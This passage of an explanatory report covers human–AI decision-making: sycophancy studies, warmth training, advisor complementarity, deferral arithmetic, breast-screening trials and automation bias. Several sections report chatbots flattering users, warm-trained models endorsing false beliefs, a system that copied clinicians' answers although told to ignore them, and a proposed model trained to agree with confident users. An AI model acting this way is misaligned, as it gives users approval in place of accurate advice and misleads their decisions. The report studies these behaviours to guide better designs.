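| Imagined dispute, adviser labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

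The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The differences therefore combine any harm from approval with any benefit from criticism, in unknown proportions. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because the crowd had already judged who was at fault, though people may care less about a quarrel that isn't theirs.

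Participants preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. This supports the account of how sycophancy arises, because a developer who trains a model on such ratings would reward approval. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on them, so that last step remains a plausible inference.

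When the researchers labelled a reply as AI-generated, participants trusted it less, but it shifted their judgement just as much. Their reported trust was therefore a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

In the first experiment, the researchers controlled what each reply said, and a friendly tone made no difference to participants' judgement. But in practice, training a model to sound friendlier may also change what it says.

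In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and trained five language models on the result. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers.

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. The answer from most models is that this is a hoax, while a warmer model's answer might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

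When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that the earth is flat, the accuracy gap between the models trained to be warm and the original models grew to 11 points. More than half of that gap was present on plain questions, so the training made the models less accurate in general as well as more agreeable. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, which is when many people turn to a chatbot for comfort.

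Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would miss the problem. The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers measured the models' answers but not what users did with them, and the harm to a joint decision depends on how many of the extra errors users catch.

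A hospital can run a similar test on any chatbot it is considering by submitting each case three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with the right diagnosis as the user's guess, and once with a wrong one. If the chatbot's answers change to match the guess, staff should leave their own guesses out of their questions.

### The most accurate model and the best partner

Training for accuracy instead of approval removes the reward for flattery, but the most accurate model may still not be the most useful to a particular person. Bansal and colleagues raised this possibility in the title of a 2021 paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*

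Suppose that half of the hospital's 1,000 scans are clear and half are difficult. The radiologist is right on 475 of the clear ones and 275 of the difficult ones, which gives her usual total of 750. She is confident on the clear scans and always keeps her own answer, but she is unsure on the difficult ones and accepts the program's answer. The hospital already has Program A. Program B is slightly less accurate overall but better on difficult scans.

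| | Clear scans right | Difficult scans right | Program alone | Radiologist with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 440 | 380 | 820 | 855 |
| Program B | 390 | 410 | 800 | 885 |

Program B makes 20 more errors than A, yet the radiologist gets 30 more scans right with B. Its extra errors are on clear scans, where she ignores it, and it does better than A on the scans where she needs help. A developer who wanted this result would give more weight in training to cases where the user is unsure. The hospital would have to keep the radiologist in the process, because B is worse than A on its own.

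### Why some agreement is useful

The radiologist may well stop accepting B's advice on difficult scans after it contradicts her on clear ones, though the example assumes she won't. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) cites earlier experiments which suggest that people lose trust in a machine mainly when it disagrees with them on cases where they feel sure. An adviser that always contradicts its user will soon have no influence, even if its advice is good.

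They build this into a simple model of behaviour. A confident person keeps her own answer. An unsure person follows the machine with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which the two agree. Suppose program A agrees with the radiologist on 87 per cent of the clear scans and program B on 75 per cent. She then follows A on 87 per cent of the difficult scans and relies on her own reading for the rest, and her expected total is

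$$475 + 0.87 \times 380 + 0.13 \times 275 \approx 841$$

The same calculation for B gives 851, so its advantage shrinks from 30 scans to 10. A third program that matched B on difficult scans but agreed with her on only 60 per cent of the clear ones would bring her to 831, fewer than with A.

Amin and his co-authors propose using two models. One learns to reproduce the person's answers on cases where she is confident, and the other learns to give correct answers on cases where she isn't confident. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They argue that a single model usually has to compromise, and illustrate this with a college that admits students from two groups. Test scores predict success best in one group and school grades in the other, so no single weighting of scores and grades suits both. A single model might avoid this compromise, though,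 if it could recognise an applicant's group and adjust the weights.

The test of the proposal used photographs of everyday objects, which people identify easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The person working alone identified 65.1 per cent correctly.

| What the model learned to do | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate on all images | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agree with the person where she is confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
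| Be accurate where the person is unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Maximise the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with the more confident one giving advice | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The fourth model was about 5 points less accurate than the first on its own, but the person did 1.8 points better with it. Agreement by itself was harmful, since the person scored lower with the second model than she would have without help. She came to trust that model because it agreed with her on easy images, and then followed its poor advice on dog breeds.

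The pair of models gave the best result, 6 points above the standard model. This is still augmentation without synergy, because the two models alone would have scored 82.6 per cent.

Amin and colleagues simulated these decisions. They estimated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 judgements of 500 images, then applied the rule described above to each decision. The figures therefore show what would happen if people followed that rule, but whether they do has yet to be tested. The researchers also stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that the person would have something to contribute.

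The simulation also assumes that a confident person never changes her mind, so a model that agrees with her on purpose does no harm. A real radiologist sometimes would change her mind, and she is confident but wrong on 25 of the 500 clear scans. A program that repeats her answer on those scans is sycophantic by design, and she may take its agreement for independent confirmation. Training the program to be accurate on clear scans too would be a safer way to earn her trust. It would still agree with her most of the time, because she is right on 95 per cent of them.

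### Expecting the machine to choose as one would oneself

Questions about what a scan shows have right answers, but many decisions depend on what a person cares about. One patient with a small nodule might want a biopsy at once, while another might prefer to wait and avoid the risks of the procedure. If either asks a chatbot to decide, it helps to know how the chatbot tends to choose.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia tested whether people can predict the choices an AI chatbot makes on a user's behalf. In January 2025, 300 Americans made choices in nine problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with small sums of real money at stake. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choice when acting for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if they came within 10 per cent.

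The researchers compared the average prediction $P$ with people's average choice $X$ and the chatbot's average choice $Y$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|P - Y|}{|P - Y| + |P - X|}$$

The measure is 1 if people predict the chatbot perfectly and 0 if they predict that it will choose exactly as people do.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 to give a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
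| Tokens out of 100 to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Guess at two-thirds of everybody's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

Across all nine problems, $r$ lay between 0.08 and 0.20, so people expected the chatbot to choose much as people do. For the bet, even this low $r$ overstates their accuracy. They predicted that GPT-4o would bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. Because the formula uses only distances, it counts an error in the wrong direction as partial success.

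Participants also projected their own tastes onto the machine. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more than others predicted, although everyone was predicting the same chatbot. The pattern also appeared in a problem participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Frequent users of AI projected about as much as others. When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead, they projected to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

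The first error may not stay as large, because GPT-4o is now an old model and a few predictions came closer to the choices of other models. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto the machine will probably last longer. People with different tastes can't all be right about what one machine will choose.

Such errors lead people to delegate too much, and a better machine can make this worse. Suppose a saver who chooses without research typically misses her ideal share of stocks by 10 percentage points. An AI assistant would miss it by 21, but she assumes its error is half that size. She expects the assistant to miss by 10.5 points, so she makes the choice herself. The developer then improves the assistant so that it misses by 19. She now expects it to miss by 9.5, hands over the decision and ends up 19 points from her ideal instead of 10.

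A user can reduce this risk by stating her preferences, and she can still keep her opinion out of the factual question by asking in two steps. The patient with the nodule can first ask what the scan shows and how likely each outcome is, without saying what she suspects or hopes. Once she has the answer, she can explain how much she dreads a biopsy and ask which choice suits her.

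## Choosing who decides which cases

On average, results have been poor when a machine advises on every case and a person makes every decision. A hospital might choose this arrangement because it seems cautious, but there are several others.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. Some experiments counted correct diagnoses and others measured the size of forecasting errors, so the researchers converted all 370 results to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

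On average, the human-AI combinations in the experiments did better than people alone, with $g$ at 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. They did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, so they did not show synergy.

| Combination compared with the better party alone | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
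| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the gap between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that writing text or making a picture includes routine parts that a person can hand to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the machine each did the whole task, and the person then made the final choice.

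Whether the person or the AI system was better alone made the largest difference to how well the combination worked. One research group had used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's advice on it.

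The studies of inflammatory lesions and ulcerative colitis showed that the same habits of accepting or rejecting a machine's answers can make a team less accurate than the machine alone when the machine is stronger than the person, but more accurate than either alone when it is weaker. A radiologist who keeps 85 per cent of her right answers when the program contradicts her, and adopts 35 per cent of its right answers when she is wrong, would get about 795 of the hospital's 1,000 scans right, fewer than the program's 820. If she had the program's accuracy and it had hers, the same habits would give about 830, more than either alone.

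The average is a weak guide to any particular process, because about 98 per cent of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. It also mainly measures the effect of machine advice, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average $g$ was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

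### What later experiments add

The meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, and this was an early hint that better AI might improve the result. But *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, found a loss again in an almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. Its October 2026 data contain 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included AI alone, they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g$ = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the outlying experiments, the loss was 0.20.

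Combinations did better in these experiments when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as a lead to follow up, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) tentatively links feedback on outcomes to higher synergy in the original 74 papers.

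### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | When it wins | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides alone | It is more accurate, and people would spoil more of its answers than they corrected | Nobody catches its errors |
| The person decides alone | Nobody has tested the machine on such cases, or its wrong advice is persuasive | She gets no help with her own errors |
| The machine advises, then the person decides | She can tell good advice from bad | She accepts wrong advice or overrides right advice |
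| The person answers first, with the machine as second reader | The two make different errors, and someone can settle their disagreements | She clings to her first answer, or the machine's answer copies hers |
| Averaging | Both give numerical estimates of similar accuracy | A poor estimate drags down a good one |
| Deferral | Each is better on a recognisable group of cases | The rule sends cases to the wrong party |

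People working alone rarely have the highest average accuracy, because those who were better than the machine usually improved further with its advice. But these averages cover only the tasks that researchers chose, and advice can also make people less accurate, as happened to the consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem that didn't suit it.

Averaging suits quantities such as the diameter of a nodule. If the radiologist's typical error is $a$, the program's is $b$, the errors are independent and neither party tends to measure too high or too low, the typical error of the average is

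$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

If her error is typically 2 millimetres and the program's is 1.5, the average of their figures is typically off by 1.25 millimetres, which is smaller than either error. If her error were 3 millimetres, the average would be off by about 1.7, and the hospital should use the program's figure alone. Averaging helps only if the worse party's error is less than about 1.7 times the better party's, or 1.3 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

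The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that no formula for yes-or-no questions is safe everywhere, but a hospital can still test a rule on its own records. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* used past mammograms (breast X-rays) to test a rule that combined the radiologist's and the program's verdicts in uncertain cases. The chance that a scan with cancer scored higher than a healthy one was 83 per cent for unaided radiologists and 88 per cent under the rule. Because the study was retrospective, it could not show how the rule would change radiologists' behaviour in daily work.

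### Whether the machine or the clinician should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and next steps. The clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and criticise both.

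One group saw the system's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted its answers and the case into the system, and could then revise them. Doctors scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group had written them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources such as Google | 75% |
| Clinician first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, clinician second | 85% |
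| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives two figures for AI alone, one in its results and one in its abstract. Neither group of clinicians did significantly better or worse than AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence of synergy.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI system's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This result favours showing the AI analysis first, but the interval almost reaches zero and the researchers describe the trial as exploratory.

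The clinician-first version also had a fault that a hospital could correct. The system received the clinician's answers before giving its own, although the researchers had told it to disregard them. Its output contained all three of her diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not received her answers. A hospital that wants a second reader should have the system finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answers. With that change, the clinician-first order might do better than it did here.

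After the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, and Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement. But their clinicians also had more experience with generative AI, as only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. Every case came with the history and test results written out, so the trial did not test which order works better when a doctor still has to question and examine the patient.

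### Deferral on the 1,000 scans

Under deferral, the radiologist and the program can each decide a share of the cases without comparing answers. The hospital sorts its 1,000 scans by the program's confidence and finds that the radiologist does better than the program on the 300 where confidence is lowest.

| | Scans | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 700 | 651 (93%) | 546 (78%) |
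| Low confidence | 300 | 169 (56%) | 204 (68%) |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 750 |

If the program decides the first group and the radiologist the second, they get 651 + 204 = 855 scans right. This is 35 more than the program alone and 105 more than the radiologist alone, and she reads 300 scans instead of 1,000. If she instead decided every scan with the program's advice, she would have to choose correctly in 76 per cent of the cases where they disagreed to get 855 right.

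Low confidence alone doesn't justify referring a scan. If the 300 scans were too blurred for anyone to read well and the radiologist got only 160 right, the total correct would fall to 811, and the hospital should let the program decide every scan.

The gain also depends on the confidence figures picking out the right scans. For each scan from the difficult group that goes to the radiologist, the expected number of right answers rises by 35/300, or about 0.117. For each scan from the easy group that goes to her by mistake, it falls by 105/700, or 0.15. If the program refers 300 scans, of which $h$ are difficult, and the misplaced scans are typical of their groups, the total is

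$$820 + 0.117h - 0.15(300 - h)$$

| Difficult scans among the 300 referred | Scans right |
|---|---|
| 300 | 855 |
| 240 | 839 |
| 180 | 823 |
| 150 | 815 |
| 90 | 799 |

The last row shows the result of random referral, because 30 per cent of all the scans are difficult. The hospital would do worse than with the program alone, and it would still be paying a radiologist to read 300 scans. To do as well as the program alone, it needs at least 169 difficult scans among those 300.

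The program may also rank the scans in the right order but give all of them confidence scores that are too high. If the rule refers every scan below 80 per cent confidence, perhaps only 100 of the difficult ones will be referred, and the total will be about 832. The hospital can recover the rest of the gain by raising the threshold, so this fault is easier to fix than a bad ordering, which no threshold can correct.

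Stated confidence is often a poor guide to who should decide a case. Shi and colleagues tried several automatic ways of choosing between the two parties, mostly by comparing their confidence, and on average these did slightly worse than the better party alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded quiz matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. When the players and an AI system disagreed, choosing by its stated confidence was hardly better than tossing a coin.

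People can also decide in advance when to let a machine act. In the same matches, an AI teammate could answer some questions without asking anyone, unless its team had muted it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73 per cent of the mutings came later than the best moment, when the AI teammate might already have lost the team points. A hospital can avoid some of this delay by testing the program on old scans before letting it decide anything.

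### Deferral in breast screening

In many countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and disagreements are settled by discussion. Most of the women are healthy, so a program that reliably recognised images with no sign of cancer could save a lot of work.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated dividing cases between an AI program and a radiologist, using past German mammograms. When the program decided every case, the share of cancers found was 2.6 percentage points lower than the radiologist's alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 2.0 points lower. When the same program decided only the cases where it was confident, 63 per cent of the total, and left the rest to the radiologist, the two shares were 2.6 and 1.0 points higher than the radiologist's alone. A program that is worse than the radiologist overall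 can therefore still improve the result if it decides only the cases where it is confident.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on this approach in daily use. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. The program tagged 57 per cent of the examinations as normal. For the 1.5 per cent it rated most suspicious, it showed an alert and marked the spot only after a radiologist had judged the images clear. Radiologists still read every examination, so the tag guided their attention but did not decide the case.

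With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

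The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose the software for each examination, and some used the AI software to read those tagged normal but switched to their old software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but much of the reported benefit depends on that correction, since the rates before it were 6.4 and 6.0.

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women. A program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial tested its use for choosing the number of readers and its use for detection together. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer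 screening* reports 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but it did not establish the 12 per cent reduction in AusDoc's headline. Screening with AI did find 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

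In both studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, let the program clear low-risk cases without a human reader. The researchers applied this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women, according to the Institut national du cancer, the French cancer institute. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* notes that the number of women called back also rose, by nearly 15 per cent. Radiologists read the remaining cases with AI support, so the extra detections and recalls do not show how good the program was at clearing scans.

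### The case for letting the machine decide alone

If a machine is more accurate than the people who supervise it, their interventions have to be very good to help. If a later version of the hospital's program gets 950 of the 1,000 scans right, a radiologist who wrongly overrides 5 per cent of those right answers will spoil about 48 scans. To break even, she would have to correct nearly all of the program's 50 errors. As the program improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could override by mistake.

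In experiments where AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person to the AI lowered performance by about half a standard deviation on average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when a decision has a checkable answer and the AI system is stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

Deferral may be only a temporary answer. It helps because the radiologist gets 204 of the 300 difficult scans right and the program gets 169. Once the program also gets 204 right, sending those scans to her will no longer improve the hospital's accuracy.

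Human checking also takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the program tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57 per cent less to read, and screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than standard double reading and called back 15 per cent fewer women. On these figures, having a human read every image adds false alarms and finds very few extra cancers.

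This argument is strong when a decision is narrow and has a correct answer, and when someone has measured how well the machine, the person and the two together make it. It does not justify handing a decision to a machine just because the machine did well on a similar one.

### Accountability, rare cases and changing conditions

Someone must be accountable when a cancer is missed. The British screening programme requires two human readers, and a hospital there cannot replace one with a program until the rules change. But a person can be accountable without reading every scan. A hospital's managers can answer for which program they bought, which cases it may decide and how they check its results. If a radiologist signs results she has not checked, the patient has someone to complain to but is no better protected. Accountability is a stronger reason for human involvement when the decision depends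 on the patient's wishes, such as whether to have a biopsy now or wait, because accuracy alone does not settle it.

Rare cases are a more serious difficulty, because a program can fail on all of them without much effect on its average. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the program had tagged as normal. If the program had decided alone, those women would have received a normal result. Its alerts led to ten times as many diagnoses, so it was still very beneficial overall, but a hospital could keep the alerts without letting the program clear anyone alone.

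Deferral does not solve this problem, because a rule based on confidence cannot refer the program's high-confidence errors. Spot checks also help little. At a rate of 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations, someone who reread 1,000 of the "normal" ones would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding no cancer. The hospital would have to reread about 77,000 to expect to find ten. It would do better to list in advance the kinds of image on which nobody has tested the program, such as those from a new scanner, and send every such image to a radiologist.

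Conditions also change after a test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that the accuracy of AI alone varied so much between studies that a screening programme can't rely on the average without testing the system locally. It concludes that the evidence needed to replace radiologists "has not been produced". It covers literature up to 2025, so it doesn't include the later MASAI results on interval cancers or the Spanish trial, but neither tested an AI system that decided every case.

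*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can test well and still go wrong later. On British mammograms from 2015 and 2016, Google's program found more cancers than the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. The researchers set its threshold using 2016 data and ran it in 2023 at two London screening services, where its results did not affect patients' care. It would have called back 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human readers.

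The program still ranked cancers above healthy images about as well as before, so this was the repairable fault, a threshold in the wrong place. After about two weeks, the researchers moved the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, still above the human readers' 4.7 per cent at both services. They could see the problem early because excess recalls show up within days. An error in the other direction would have been harder to notice, because British women are screened every three years and many of the missed cancers would have come to light only between screenings.

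## Automation bias in pilots, clinicians and soldiers

Many joint decision processes rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. But people tend to check a machine less closely when it is usually right, which makes them more likely to miss its errors.

### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes automation bias to the limits of human attention. A person can't watch everything at once, so she watches whatever seems most likely to need attention.

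Suppose the radiologist needs four minutes to check each of the program's results thoroughly, and doing so always catches any error. If the program is wrong on 180 of 1,000 scans, she finds an error every 22 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong on only 5, she finds one every 13 hours, and with patients waiting, checking would seem a waste of her time.

Once a clinician stops checking a program's readings of scans, she also stops learning about its failures. A missed tumour looks the same as a correct "no finding" on the day, because the patient goes home either way. Even if she checked every scan, a program that errs 5 times in 1,000 would have about a 61 per cent chance of making no mistakes for her to find in the next 100.

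Complacency and automation bias affect different parts of a radiologist's work. If a program sorts incoming scans by urgency while she dictates reports, complacency may keep her from noticing that it has stopped sorting. Automation bias affects a decision she is making, such as whether to accept a mark that software has placed on the scan she is reading.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated automation bias from complacency by varying how a decision aid failed. Participants used an aid that worked repeatedly before its first failure, when it gave either wrong advice, to test for automation bias, or no advice, to test for complacency. Missing advice is particularly difficult for users because they have no recommendation to question and must notice that one is absent.

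The 2010 review found complacency in both experts and beginners when several tasks compete for their attention. But researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

### How a more reliable machine can increase missed failures

People may miss a larger share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

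Whether the total number of missed errors rises depends on how fast the user's vigilance falls. The shares in this example are invented.

| Program's errors per 1,000 scans | Share the radiologist misses | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50% | 90 |
| 120 | 80% | 96 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 |

The first improvement to the program leaves patients slightly worse off. After the second, the clinician misses nearly all of the program's errors, but only half as many get past her as at the start because the program makes fewer of them. Missing a high share of the program's errors therefore doesn't prove that a hospital should have kept the older program.

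Catching a smaller share of a better program's errors does make the process fragile. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the best program's errors rise from 50 back to 180, a radiologist who still misses 90 per cent of them will miss 162, which is 72 more than she missed when the original program made the same number of errors.

### The cockpit experiments

In a 1999 paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000).

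The aid sometimes failed to announce an event that the instruments displayed. Volunteers with the aid missed about 41 per cent of these events, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. At other times the aid gave a wrong instruction, and volunteers followed it about 65 per cent of the time even though the instruments contradicted it.

These rates apply only to the moments when the aid failed, so they don't show that pilots would be safer without one. Suppose a flight has 100 events and the pilot responds to every event the aid announces. If the aid announces 95, she misses 41 per cent of the other 5, or about 2. Without an aid she would miss 3. If the aid announces only 90, she misses about 4 and would do better without it. On these assumptions, the aid has to announce at least 93 of the 100 events to reduce the number she misses.

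Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998), because students might lack a pilot's discipline. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials. In the experiment, they missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures that they had to notice for themselves. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other indicators did not show a fire. Some later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had not been there, so pilots' accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

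The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors. All the pilots used the automation, so the experiment can't show how many of the events they would have missed without it.

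### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

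| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to give the correct rating. Their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Only five radiologists were in the very experienced group, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

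Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so there are no unaided readings to show how many of the wrong ratings they would have given anyway. The drop in accuracy shows that the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but the figures in the last column don't measure how often the suggestions misled them.

The experiment also contained far more wrong advice than a good program would give. If 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, as in the main set, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 617 of 1,000 mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 713. If only 5 per cent were wrong and both groups stayed as vigilant as in the experiment, the figures would be about 767 and 805, and the benefit of experience would shrink from 96 images to 38.

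### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of stained tissue were tumour cells. A genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, so a bad estimate can lead to the wrong treatment.

Each participant made estimates for 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, for the same images with AI predictions. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

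Rosbach and colleagues distinguish automation bias from anchoring. To measure automation bias, they used 25 per cent tumour cells as a cut-off, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. They counted a case whenever a participant had first been on the right side of the cut-off, the AI prediction was on the wrong side, and the participant's second estimate was on the wrong side too. To measure anchoring, they looked at how far second estimates moved towards the prediction, whether or not it was right. Their statistical model gives approximately

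$$F = c + 0.55\,I + 0.44\,A$$

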